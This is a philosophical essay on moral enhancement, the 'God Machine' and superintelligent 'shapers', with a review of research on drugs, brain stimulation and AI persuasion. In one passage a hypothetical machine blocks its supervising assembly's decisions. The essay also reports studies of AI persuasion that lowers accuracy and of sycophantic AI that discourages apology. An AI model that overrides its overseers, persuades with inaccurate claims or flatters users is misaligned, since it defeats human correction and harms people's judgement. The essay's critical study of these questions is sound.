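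When the machine acts also matters. In the 2012 story, it acts on an intention that already exists. In the 2016 version, it acts either when someone is about to decide or immediately afterwards. If it always acts afterwards, people can still decide to commit murder, although no murders happen. A libertarian could accept this more easily than most interventions. Deciding to kill is itself wrong, so people who can freely make or reject that decision still seem to have what Plantinga calls significant freedom. Mackie could still object to the wicked decisions, but they would have no victims. If the machine acts before the decision, it prevents the wicked decision too, but takes away the freedom to make it.

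### Frankfurt's idle intervener

The idea that a device can leave people free as long as it never acts comes from a 1969 paper by Frankfurt, *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. Diéguez and Véliz (2017), in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, summarise its central case. Jones plans to shoot Smith. Black wants this too but worries that Jones will lose his nerve, so he arranges to manipulate Jones secretly if Jones hesitates. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, without hesitating. He could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems fully responsible for it. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza built their case of Joe and the child on the pier in the same way.

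In Persson and Savulescu's version of the case, you weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. A "freaky mechanism" in your brain would have made you decide that way if you had been about to decide wrongly, but it did not activate. They accept that you were not free to decide wrongly, but they think you deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because you decided for exactly the same reasons.

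The comparison works well for someone who never thinks of murdering anybody, but it does not cover the people on whom the God Machine acts. Frankfurt's case gives no support to the claim that Jones acts freely if Black has to manipulate him, and a would-be murderer whose mind the machine has changed does not freely refrain from murder. In the 2012 story, such people are rare because of moral enhancement. Without it, the machine would often have to act, and much of the good conduct in the world would result from its interventions.

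A second difference is that Jones brings about Smith's death, whereas most people under the God Machine refrain from killing. If a man ignores a ringing phone, not knowing that the line would have gone dead as soon as he answered, we can blame him for ignoring it but hardly for missing the conversation. Similarly, someone who rejects the idea of murdering her enemy can take credit for rejecting it, but not for her enemy's survival, since the machine would have prevented the murder anyway.

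Libertarian critics of Frankfurt ask how Black could know in time what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign reliably reveals the decision, it looks determined, and a libertarian will deny that Jones made it freely. If there is no such sign, Black has to wait for the decision, and Jones could have decided otherwise. The God Machine can wait because it only needs to stop the killing, but a shaper that wanted to prevent the bad decision itself would have to act before Jones made it.

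### The freedom to fall

The bioethicist John Harris had objected to moral bioenhancement before the God Machine appeared. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argued that the only reliable ways to improve people morally are general improvements in thinking and old methods such as education and parental supervision. He drew on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man able to stand but "free to fall". In a passage that Diéguez and Véliz quote, Harris claimed that without this freedom good cannot be a choice, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

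The freedom to fall could mean the freedom to do wrong or the freedom to choose it. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, thinks the difference matters because someone who can no longer act on immoral motives may still have them. The philosopher Thomas Douglas defines an intervention as a moral enhancement only if it can be expected to improve a person's motives, so merely restricting action would not count. Persson and Savulescu agree that the freaky mechanism is not a moral enhancement, since it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do right. Pugh also finds Harris inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters. Harris ties it to both autonomy and virtue, which need not go together. Someone under the God Machine might lose some autonomy and still be kind for good reasons.

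In *How to be Good* (2016), Harris compared life with the freaky mechanism to being in a room that you do not know is locked. You are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that if you want to stay, you still stay freely, because the lock plays no part in your decision. They add a version in which you have no idea whether the door is locked, and you could check but don't bother because you want to stay anyway. You freely refrain from checking, and they find it peculiar to suppose that whether you also stay freely depends on whether the door is locked.

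Harris (2016) answered in *Moral Blindness* with other freedoms that people can lose without noticing. In one example, the authorities secretly cancel your passport. You never try to travel, so you never find out, but you have still lost the freedom to travel. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. If the God Machine swapped them for sugar, these people would lose that control over their deaths, even if they died without trying to take the pills. If it erased Harris's knowledge of Italian overnight, Harris would be worse off even if no occasion to speak it ever came up again.

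These examples show that people can lose an option they never use, but not that someone with a cancelled passport who stays at home does so unfreely. Harris cites Locke's discussion of a man in a locked room, who stays voluntarily although he is not at liberty to leave. The God Machine likewise takes away some of people's ability to do otherwise, but most of them remain the source of what they do.

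Harris's examples also all involve options that people have good reason to want, whereas people may not lose much by being unable to torture children. Diéguez and Véliz make this point with the example of Jane, who has one dollar to spend in a shop where everything costs a dollar. In one version the shop sells ninety-nine items, and in the other it also sells a bag of rat poison, which she has no use for. Jane buys the same chocolate in both, and it seems absurd to call her less free in the shop without the poison.

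Unlike Jane, who never wanted the poison, Mara wants to hide the defect and a would-be murderer wants to kill. A shaper that removes these options takes away something they would have used. For such people, Persson and Savulescu argue instead that no right to autonomy includes a right to commit atrocities, and that whatever is good about the freedom to commit them is tiny compared with the harm to the victims. This argument justifies the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine leaves everyone free.

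*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker and colleagues, 2014) quotes Savulescu and Persson's comparison with criminal law: "We are not free to commit serious crime even now". But the law forbids murder while leaving people able to commit it. Persson and Savulescu later acknowledged this difference. They accept that the machine may interfere with people's lives more than the law does, but think the horror of the acts it prevents justifies this.

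### What else Harris thinks people would lose

Harris also argued that if people can have obligations without being able to do otherwise, we have to give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu deny this. The principle requires that a person be able to do what she ought to do, and the mechanism removes only her ability to do what she ought not to do. Harris also assumes in this argument that obligation is incompatible with determinism, though elsewhere Harris says that some version of compatibilism is probably right. In a note to *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), Harris concedes that this assumption begs the question in the dispute over compatibilism.

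Harris also worried that the machine would prevent anyone from learning from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother about parents who tortured their small daughter and asks why anyone should come to know good and evil "when it costs so much". This answer is persuasive about torture but less helpful to a shaper that wants people never to do wrong, which would have to block petty thefts as well.

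Diéguez and Véliz report that Harris later said moral enhancement would remove "some significant measure of our freedom" rather than all of it, and that some forms would leave room for liberty. Harris's main complaint became that changing people's emotions bypasses their reasoning, which is an objection to a different kind of intervention. Harris in turn accuses Persson and Savulescu of changing their position. In 2008 they wanted moral enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction, and they thought it should be compulsory if it was safe. Since then they have written mostly about strengthening motivation. Someone with stronger moral motives may still do wrong, so a shaper that wants a guarantee will be tempted to add something like the God Machine.

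Savulescu and Persson argued more generally that moral bioenhancement cannot reduce freedom. If people can be free when their choices are determined, then causing them to choose well more often leaves them free. If freedom requires that nothing determine their choices, then the enhancement cannot be completely effective, because people's freedom will limit it. The second half of the argument is too optimistic, because a sufficiently powerful intervention might turn an undetermined choice into a determined one. The enhancement would then be completely effective, and the freedom would be gone.

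### Little Alex and the angry rival

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller calls a similar worry the "Little Alex" problem, after the narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex is a violent teenager whom the state conditions to feel severely sick at the thought of hurting anyone. The prison chaplain doubts that a man who cannot choose to be good is good at all.

Alex's treatment disturbs readers partly because it leaves him unable to defend himself and ruins the music he loves. These harms have little to do with his being unable to choose violence, and the God Machine would cause neither. But both interventions leave a violent person's desires as they were. Alex still wants to hit people and avoids it only to escape the nausea. A would-be murderer under the God Machine may still hate his victim and stops only because the machine stops him. Neither man has become a better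 person, which is a good reason not to call blocking a moral improvement, but this does not show that people whom the machine never blocks are unfree.

Diéguez and Véliz argue that a person who has really improved may gain as many options as she loses. They describe a woman whose rival is making her life impossible. She sees no way out except leaving the city or killing her rival. After moral enhancement, she feels less hatred and fear and understands the conflict better. She may no longer be capable of murder, but she now sees that she could make amends or try to win her rival over. Diéguez and Véliz think these become real options once she has thought of them.

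The God Machine would do much less for this woman. It would block the murder but leave her hatred and fear in place, so she would still see only two ways out, and she could take only one of them. If a shaper only stops Mara from hiding the defect, she will not notice that she could explain the delay to her boss in a way that protects her bonus. Diéguez and Véliz defend improving people well, but their argument about new options offers little support for blocking wrong decisions.

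### Changing a decision and nothing else

In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young doubts that the machine is intelligible, given how philosophers usually relate beliefs, desires, intentions and intentional action. Young argues that any technology that intervenes directly in moral conduct must overcome the same objections.

If the machine deletes only Mara's intention to hide the defect, she will probably form it again a moment later, because she still wants the bonus and believes that nobody will get hurt. If the machine deletes it every time, she will be unable to settle on a plan that seems sensible to her. The machine could instead give her the intention to report the defect, but then she would be doing something she saw no reason to do. Persson and Savulescu suggest that the machine could make people forget the whole thing. That might work for a sudden impulse to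 hit someone, but Mara has a test report on her desk that will remind her of the defect.

To make the change last, the machine would have to alter her desires or beliefs as well. Blocking a decision would then differ only in degree from altering someone's motives. The machine may still be possible, since people sometimes change their minds without knowing why, but this problem suggests that it could not stop a determined wrongdoer for long with one tiny adjustment.

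Young also points out that people seem unable to give warranted praise, to others or to themselves, for refraining from grossly immoral acts. The machine works unnoticed, so a man who felt murderous and then calmed down cannot tell whether he calmed himself. The designers could solve this by telling people whenever the machine had acted, but that would end the secrecy, and some people would learn that they had tried to commit murder.

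### Power that nobody uses

Most of the argument so far has been about whether one person, considered alone, could have done otherwise. Sparrow (2014), in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects that freedom is also a relation between people. Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who imagines a slave with a kind master. The master could thwart any of the slave's plans but chooses not to, so the slave lives as he likes. Most people would still say the slave is not free, because he lives under the master's power whether or not the master uses it.

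Pettit concludes that freedom requires "non-domination". He says one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the person who undergoes it has no control over it, so even kind and sensible interference can be arbitrary. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) reports Pettit's comparison with a horse whose rider lets it wander where it pleases but can pull on its bridle at any time.

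Frankfurt's argument does not answer this objection. Even if the freaky mechanism never intervenes in your life, Pettit would still say that whoever controls it dominates you. Sparrow adds that the God Machine could use the techniques that prevent murder to control people's motives in general. He concludes that the machine takes away all of people's freedom, including their freedom to fall.

"Altogether" seems too strong. Luck notes that Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees. If the machine could only prevent murder, its subjects would be much less dominated than slaves. But Savulescu and Persson's machine reads and rewrites every kind of mental state, and it teaches and improves itself. Harris doubts that such a machine would keep to its designers' rules. It might persuade itself that the pleasures of sight and sex lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be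 blind and incapable of sexual pleasure.

Harris also asked who would review the machine's operations. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, which could decide borderline cases. They would keep two permanent lists, one of acts the machine prevents, such as killing and torturing innocent people, and one of acts it allows. If assembly members were about to move an act from one list to the other, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes. But it gives the machine power over the people who are supposed to supervise it. If its designers had put the wrong act on a permanent list, the assembly could not correct them.

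Sparrow thinks education differs from brain manipulation because a teacher who shapes a child's values must be prepared to justify them and might lose the argument, whereas someone who manipulates a brain treats the person as an object. Sparrow thinks this difference affects freedom even if both methods change the brain in the same way. Sparrow also doubts that people who cannot handle their present technologies would use this one well. An authoritarian government would probably find it easier to make people docile than to make them act for the right reasons.

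### A friendly superintelligence as a master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Sparrow extended the argument to any superintelligence, including one that means well. It runs roughly like this, in Luck's reconstruction:

1. Freedom is something we ought to want.
2. We cannot be free while something dominates us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
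4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that the fourth step holds even if the AI always asks people what they want, because a government that listens to its citizens still dominates them unless they can check its power. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", according to which free citizens can look one another in the eye as equals. Humans could not do this with a superintelligence, and would in effect be its pets. An AI unable to act against human interests might avoid the problem, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, and is unsure that something with such limits on its desires would be genuinely intelligent.

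If this argument works, a superintelligence dominates Mara as soon as it can change her mind. Leaving her alone does not free her, just as a master's kindness does not free his slave. To stop dominating her, the superintelligence would have to give up the power, for example by permanently locking itself out of human minds. The argument is therefore an objection to anyone having the power to reshape people, and gives no special reason to prefer one way of using it over another.

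Luck replies that the same argument would count against God. A perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful God could also interfere in people's choices, and they would have no control over it. He might consult them first, but they could not remove him and could hardly deal with him as equals. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument and hopes that God exists has to find a relevant difference between God and the AI. Luck goes through Sparrow's reasons and finds that all of them apply to God.

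Philosophers often define God as perfectly good, whereas an AI might have subtly bad values or malfunction. This makes God a safer master, but on Pettit's view people are not free under any master, however safe. Persson and Savulescu also question whether God is safer. They think a God who could prevent the torture of children but doesn't is no more obviously trustworthy than their machine.

Luck's own solution is to reject the first step. Luck imagines a future in which new technologies have made humanity decadent and fearful. Humanity decides to protect its luxuries by attacking every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one version, a friendly superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the superintelligence can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future,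 even though it is the only one in which the AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while something exists that would interfere for the right reasons. Luck compares this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because children could not otherwise get the care and intimacy they need.

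Luck recognises that the comparison with parents is limited, because adults are not vulnerable in the way that children are. Luck also concedes to Sparrow that people under a friendly superintelligence would be less free, and argues only that this might not be bad overall. The reply therefore does not show that people could be both reliably good and fully free. People who would be sorry to learn that God exists can also accept the parallel with God and still agree with Sparrow's conclusion. Nor is Luck especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of master.

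### The last $250

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky looks at a different loss, which can occur even when an AI helps people get what they want. He imagines a very powerful AI whose goal is for you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 without its help, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest.

You seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the full $1,000,000, so on this second view your work made no difference to how much you ended up with. Yudkowsky compares this AI with a more generous one that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you are going to earn.

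| What you earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you $1,000,000 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives you four thousand times the $250, yet it leaves you more control over the total, because every dollar you earn adds a dollar to it. The first AI cancels the effect of your effort until you earn more than $1,000,000.

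A defender of the first AI can say that once it has handed over the $250 and left, your effort matters a great deal, because if you stopped working then, you would have only $250. This is true if we hold the gift fixed. But the AI based the size of the gift on a prediction of your effort, so we can also hold its policy fixed, and then your effort doesn't change the total. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already acted on a prediction of your choice.

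The second AI might instead give you $1,000,000 because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. You would receive the same money and do the same work, but the AI would have adjusted the gift if you had been going to earn more or less. How much you control the result therefore depends on what the AI was trying to achieve. Turner's version of compatibilism similarly made Mara's freedom depend on the shaper's purpose. Yudkowsky accepts that this is awkward for an AI that is trying to help, but thinks people may reasonably care how they reach a result as well as what it is. They may not want to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent".

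The God Machine treats murder as the first AI treats money. However many people decide to kill, the number of murders stays at zero, so nobody's decision affects it. Losing control over that number seems much less regrettable than losing control over one's income. A woman whose neighbour hates her has every reason to want her survival not to depend on his decision. The loss would be more serious if a shaper blocked every wrong decision, including the small ones. Mara could then have no effect on whether a colleague got fair credit or a customer heard the truth, because the shaper would ensure the right result whatever she was inclined to do.

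Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence might help people best by giving them a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand and use. People learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying for an exception. A God Machine with a short, published list of forbidden acts would be closer to this than one that judged each case on its merits, though it would still work by changing minds. A shaper could also leave minds alone and change what happens around them, for example by giving Mara's firm test equipment that sends every result straight to the safety regulator. Mara would know about the equipment and could plan around it, and customers would be safe from this defect. But she would be just as willing as before to hide the next defect that the equipment missed.

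## What drugs, brain stimulation and AI conversation do to moral conduct

To get Mara to report the next defect willingly, a shaper would have to change her motives, beliefs or judgement. Researchers have tried to make small changes like this with drugs, electric currents through the scalp and, more recently, AI conversation. Some researchers ask people what they think is right, others watch what people choose in a laboratory game, usually with small sums of money, and a few check what people do in their own lives. An intervention can change one of these without changing the others. Mara could say that hiding a defect is wrong, give generously to a stranger in an experiment, and still leave the defect out of her report.

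### Serotonin drugs in the laboratory and in court records

Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which doctors often prescribe for depression, increase the activity of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Experiments that lowered serotonin suggested that it helps people hold back when they expect a bad outcome. According to *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, even a modest reduction removes this tendency.

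In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) studied how drugs affect people's willingness to inflict pain on themselves or others for money. They had already found that most people are more reluctant to hurt someone else than to hurt themselves. According to *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, an SSRI made people more averse to causing harm, and levodopa, which increases dopamine, made them less altruistic.

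Being more averse to causing harm does not always make someone act better. Harris and Chan asked whether Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a terrorist on a plane while other passengers stayed in their seats, would have done so if he had been averse to hurting people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence then available came from hypothetical dilemmas about harming innocent people, so it would be rash to apply it to Schuringa. The same caution applies to Mara, whose colleagues may lose their bonuses if she reports the defect. Nobody has tested whether an SSRI would make her more reluctant to harm her colleagues by reporting it or to harm the product's users by staying silent.

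The first large placebo-controlled trial of an SSRI against violent reoffending did not find that the drug reduced it. Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, randomly assigned 630 impulsive men in Australia, all with at least two convictions for violence, to take the SSRI sertraline or a placebo for a year. Court records showed that 22.6% of the sertraline group and 22.5% of the placebo group committed a violent offence within 12 months. The result is uncertain enough to be consistent with sertraline reducing violent reoffending by a quarter or increasing it by a third.

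An earlier pilot study with no placebo group found that men became less impulsive, angry and violent after three months on sertraline. In the trial, impulsiveness scores fell by about 18 points on sertraline and 19 on placebo, so the drug would have looked very effective without a placebo group. These scores come from fewer than half of the men.

Sertraline may still help some men. Only about a quarter were taking their tablets regularly after a year. Nurses and psychologists supported both groups, which may have reduced offending in both. Over two years, 28.2% of the sertraline group committed a domestic violence offence, compared with 35.7% of the placebo group. But Butler and colleagues had not planned the two-year comparison in advance, and the smaller difference after one year could easily have been due to chance. Even if the drug reduces domestic violence, more than a quarter of the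 men given it still offended.

### Oxytocin and brain stimulation

*Economic games and social neuroscience methods* describes three experiments by De Dreu and colleagues on oxytocin, a hormone involved in attachment. People took oxytocin or a placebo through the nose, then played games between rival groups. Those who took oxytocin trusted and favoured their own group more, but were no more hostile to the other group. A later review, *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, reaches a similar conclusion.

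But *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites one experiment in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when the groups were not competing. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* links the body's own oxytocin to the disappearance of favouritism. The effect probably depends on the situation. If Mara sees her colleagues as her group and the product's users as strangers, oxytocin might make her more loyal to the firm and less likely to report the defect.

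Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current through the scalp to make part of the brain more or less active. Researchers compare it with sham stimulation, which imitates the procedure without the treatment. In *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior*, Yuan, Tolomeo and colleagues (2021) pooled trials that gave healthy young adults a single session. Stimulation meant to increase brain activity made people more prosocial by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.43). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received it was more prosocial than about 61% of the sham group, compared with 50% if it had no effect. Yuan and colleagues note that individual trials gave inconsistent results.

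When people share money with someone better off than they are, fast electrical rhythms at the front of the brain tend to be in step with those further back. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, found that strengthening this coordination made people more altruistic.

There is much less evidence about daily life. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* found 48 relevant studies up to January 2016, but *Cultivating conscience* repeats a warning that such experiments took place in "largely contrived" circumstances. Sharing an experimenter's money after one session of stimulation is very different from giving up a bonus months later.

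### Chatbots and moral judgements

AI conversation has produced larger changes, at least in what people say they believe. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a May 2023 experiment that tested advice about whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others. The advice swayed people even when it came without an argument. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a more recent experiment in which people seldom adopted AI moral advice that had a bad justification. Both results could be right, since people may supply their own reasons when a chatbot gives none but reject advice when they see that its reasoning is poor.

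*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with two chatbots, one that put moral rules first and one that put overall well-being first. 124 people were randomly assigned to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and they moved towards its principles. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured good outcomes. Two weeks later, when people answered alone, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. But the dilemmas were the same, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

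In a second experiment with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues asked about 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. People whom the first chatbot had made more attached to rules were less willing to support new policies of almost every kind. The second chatbot's influence did not carry over consistently. This suggests that a conversation can affect opinions on subjects it did not cover, though not always in a direction the chatbot's designer would want. The finding depends on a statistical model of how the chatbot's influence spread, and the policies were imaginary.

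Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view if someone's rating was low and a more lenient view if it was high. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and both changes were still present two weeks later. The same pattern could arise because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out, but a study this small needs repeating. People's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less.

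In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgement of a trolley dilemma after reading an AI's counterarguments. No group read counterarguments from a human, so the result may reflect people's confidence in such judgements more than any influence specific to AI.

### What makes AI more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the person or using a larger model. But where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made their claims less accurate.

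AI can now shift people's opinions more in text conversation than highly skilled persuaders can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Each tried to persuade people to support a policy. In the first experiment, relative to a neutral chat, AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale and the debaters moved them by about 8.

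The AI systems seemed to win mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 and took more than a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. A shaper could therefore persuade Mara with either her own test data or false claims about the defect, so her agreement would not show that it had improved her reasoning.

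### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions, which required entering their name and email address on another website. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The researchers found no significant correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many extra signatures it got, although they had only 15 versions to compare in the first experiment and 8 in the second. Giving people information about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already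 did. If this carries over to Mara's case, evidence about the defect might convince her that it is dangerous without getting her to report it. It might be easier to get a report from a colleague who already thought she should make one but kept putting it off.

AI can also persuade people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser by 7 pence.

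But AI does not always have this effect when people ask it for advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to charity if they won. Those who discussed the decision with an AI chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another person and £30.40 for those who received no advice. These differences could have been due to chance, even though people rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers.

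The most likely explanation is that Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise money, while Maier and colleagues told theirs only to discuss the decision. When Maier and colleagues put the choice directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers'. An AI that makes generous choices itself may not make the people it talks to more generous.

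The evidence about what people do after they go home is weaker. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, but so did 59.5% of a control group who had only talked about their hobbies. The advice was mostly about improving people's own lives, and nobody checked whether they had followed it.

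### How long the changes last

Studies commonly follow up after two weeks, and effects often look durable by then. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a guided conversation with AI increased people's intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong, by 0.41 standard deviations, and the effect was just as large after 14 days.

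Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations about policy. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, people made a new decision about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on it. People had only one or a few short conversations, so regular contact might have a more lasting effect.

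### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

AI can also make people less inclined to put things right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers then tested the effects of this flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Those who read a flattering reply were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who read an unflattering one, by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, and the difference was 10%.

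These experiments compared flattering replies with unflattering ones, so some of the difference may come from honest replies making people more willing to apologise. They also measured willingness to apologise, and some people who say they will apologise never do. In a 2025 preprint of the work, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference may have arisen because the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

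In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to a flattering AI became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they spent about as much time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a flattering AI blamed the other person in a conflict no more than those who talked to a neutral one. This seems to conflict with Cheng's results, but Cheng's first two experiments compared flattery with replies that sided against the user, which could explain some of the difference.

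When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three kinds of AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. A superintelligence that gave people the conversations they preferred might therefore make them worse at admitting their mistakes.

### What a superintelligence would have to add

No experiment has made people reliably do right, so we can only infer what a superintelligence could achieve. Unlike these researchers, it could talk to Mara every day for years, learn which reasons move her, and combine conversation with drugs or more precise changes to her brain. The modest results so far therefore do not set an upper limit.

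A superintelligence would still need an intervention that works on nearly everyone, nearly every time, which is different in kind from raising an average. An intervention that gets 20 more people in every 100 to sign a petition leaves many others unmoved. A reliable one would also have to work when doing right requires a large sacrifice. Signing a petition takes a few minutes and the donors gave up less than £1, but Mara stands to lose a bonus. The intervention would also have to work in situations that nobody had discussed with her, including some that the superintelligence had not foreseen.

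If the effects kept fading, the superintelligence could renew them by talking to Mara before every report. She might then report every defect, but she would be relying on constant prompting, and her character might be no better than before. Changing her character would require effects that lasted after the conversations stopped.

Better persuasion would not settle which moral views to promote. Teng's chatbot made people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, and Lyu's two chatbots pulled people towards rival moral theories.

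The superintelligence would also need a way to tell whether it had succeeded. Butler and colleagues could count convictions, but convictions miss violence that never reaches a court. If Mara hides a defect that nobody else has noticed, there may be no record of it until the product hurts someone. The petition experiments suggest that changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in conduct, so the superintelligence would have to watch what Mara does when she thinks nobody is checking, not just ask her what she believes.

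## Strengthening moral judgement or installing moral conclusions

A superintelligence that could change people's moral views would have to decide whether to give them conclusions or make them better at reaching their own. Schaefer (2015) draws this distinction in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*. Direct moral enhancement aims to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is right. Indirect moral enhancement aims to help people more reliably arrive at the right beliefs, motives and actions, without specifying what those are.

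Installing a belief in Mara is therefore direct, and strengthening her judgement is indirect unless the shaper is only trying to get the report.

The shaper's purpose matters as much as its method. Suppose it thinks people should be more altruistic, and it trains Mara in whichever habits of reasoning tend to produce altruists. Schaefer counts this as direct enhancement because the shaper "rigged the game" by choosing the habits for the conclusions they tend to produce. A drug that improved her reasoning in general would be indirect enhancement, even though it acted on her brain. Schaefer's objections do not apply to ordinary argument, since someone who hears an argument can still judge it for herself.

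### Why leave people room to be wrong

Schaefer argues against direct enhancement on a large scale, drawing much of the argument from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Enhancers think other people make moral mistakes, but they have no good reason to think they make none themselves. Mill's example of this fallibility was Marcus Aurelius, a wise and philosophical emperor who persecuted Christians because he thought society would fall apart without a shared doctrine. Every policy carries a risk of error, but people who object to a tax can campaign against it, whereas a programme that changes what people believe also removes their objections to it.

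Even if an enhancer tried to avoid this problem by promoting only values that nearly everyone shares, such as justice and altruism, people would still disagree about what justice requires and how much they should give up for strangers. A shaper precise enough to strengthen Mara's altruism would have to decide how much her colleagues' bonuses count against the safety of people she will never meet.

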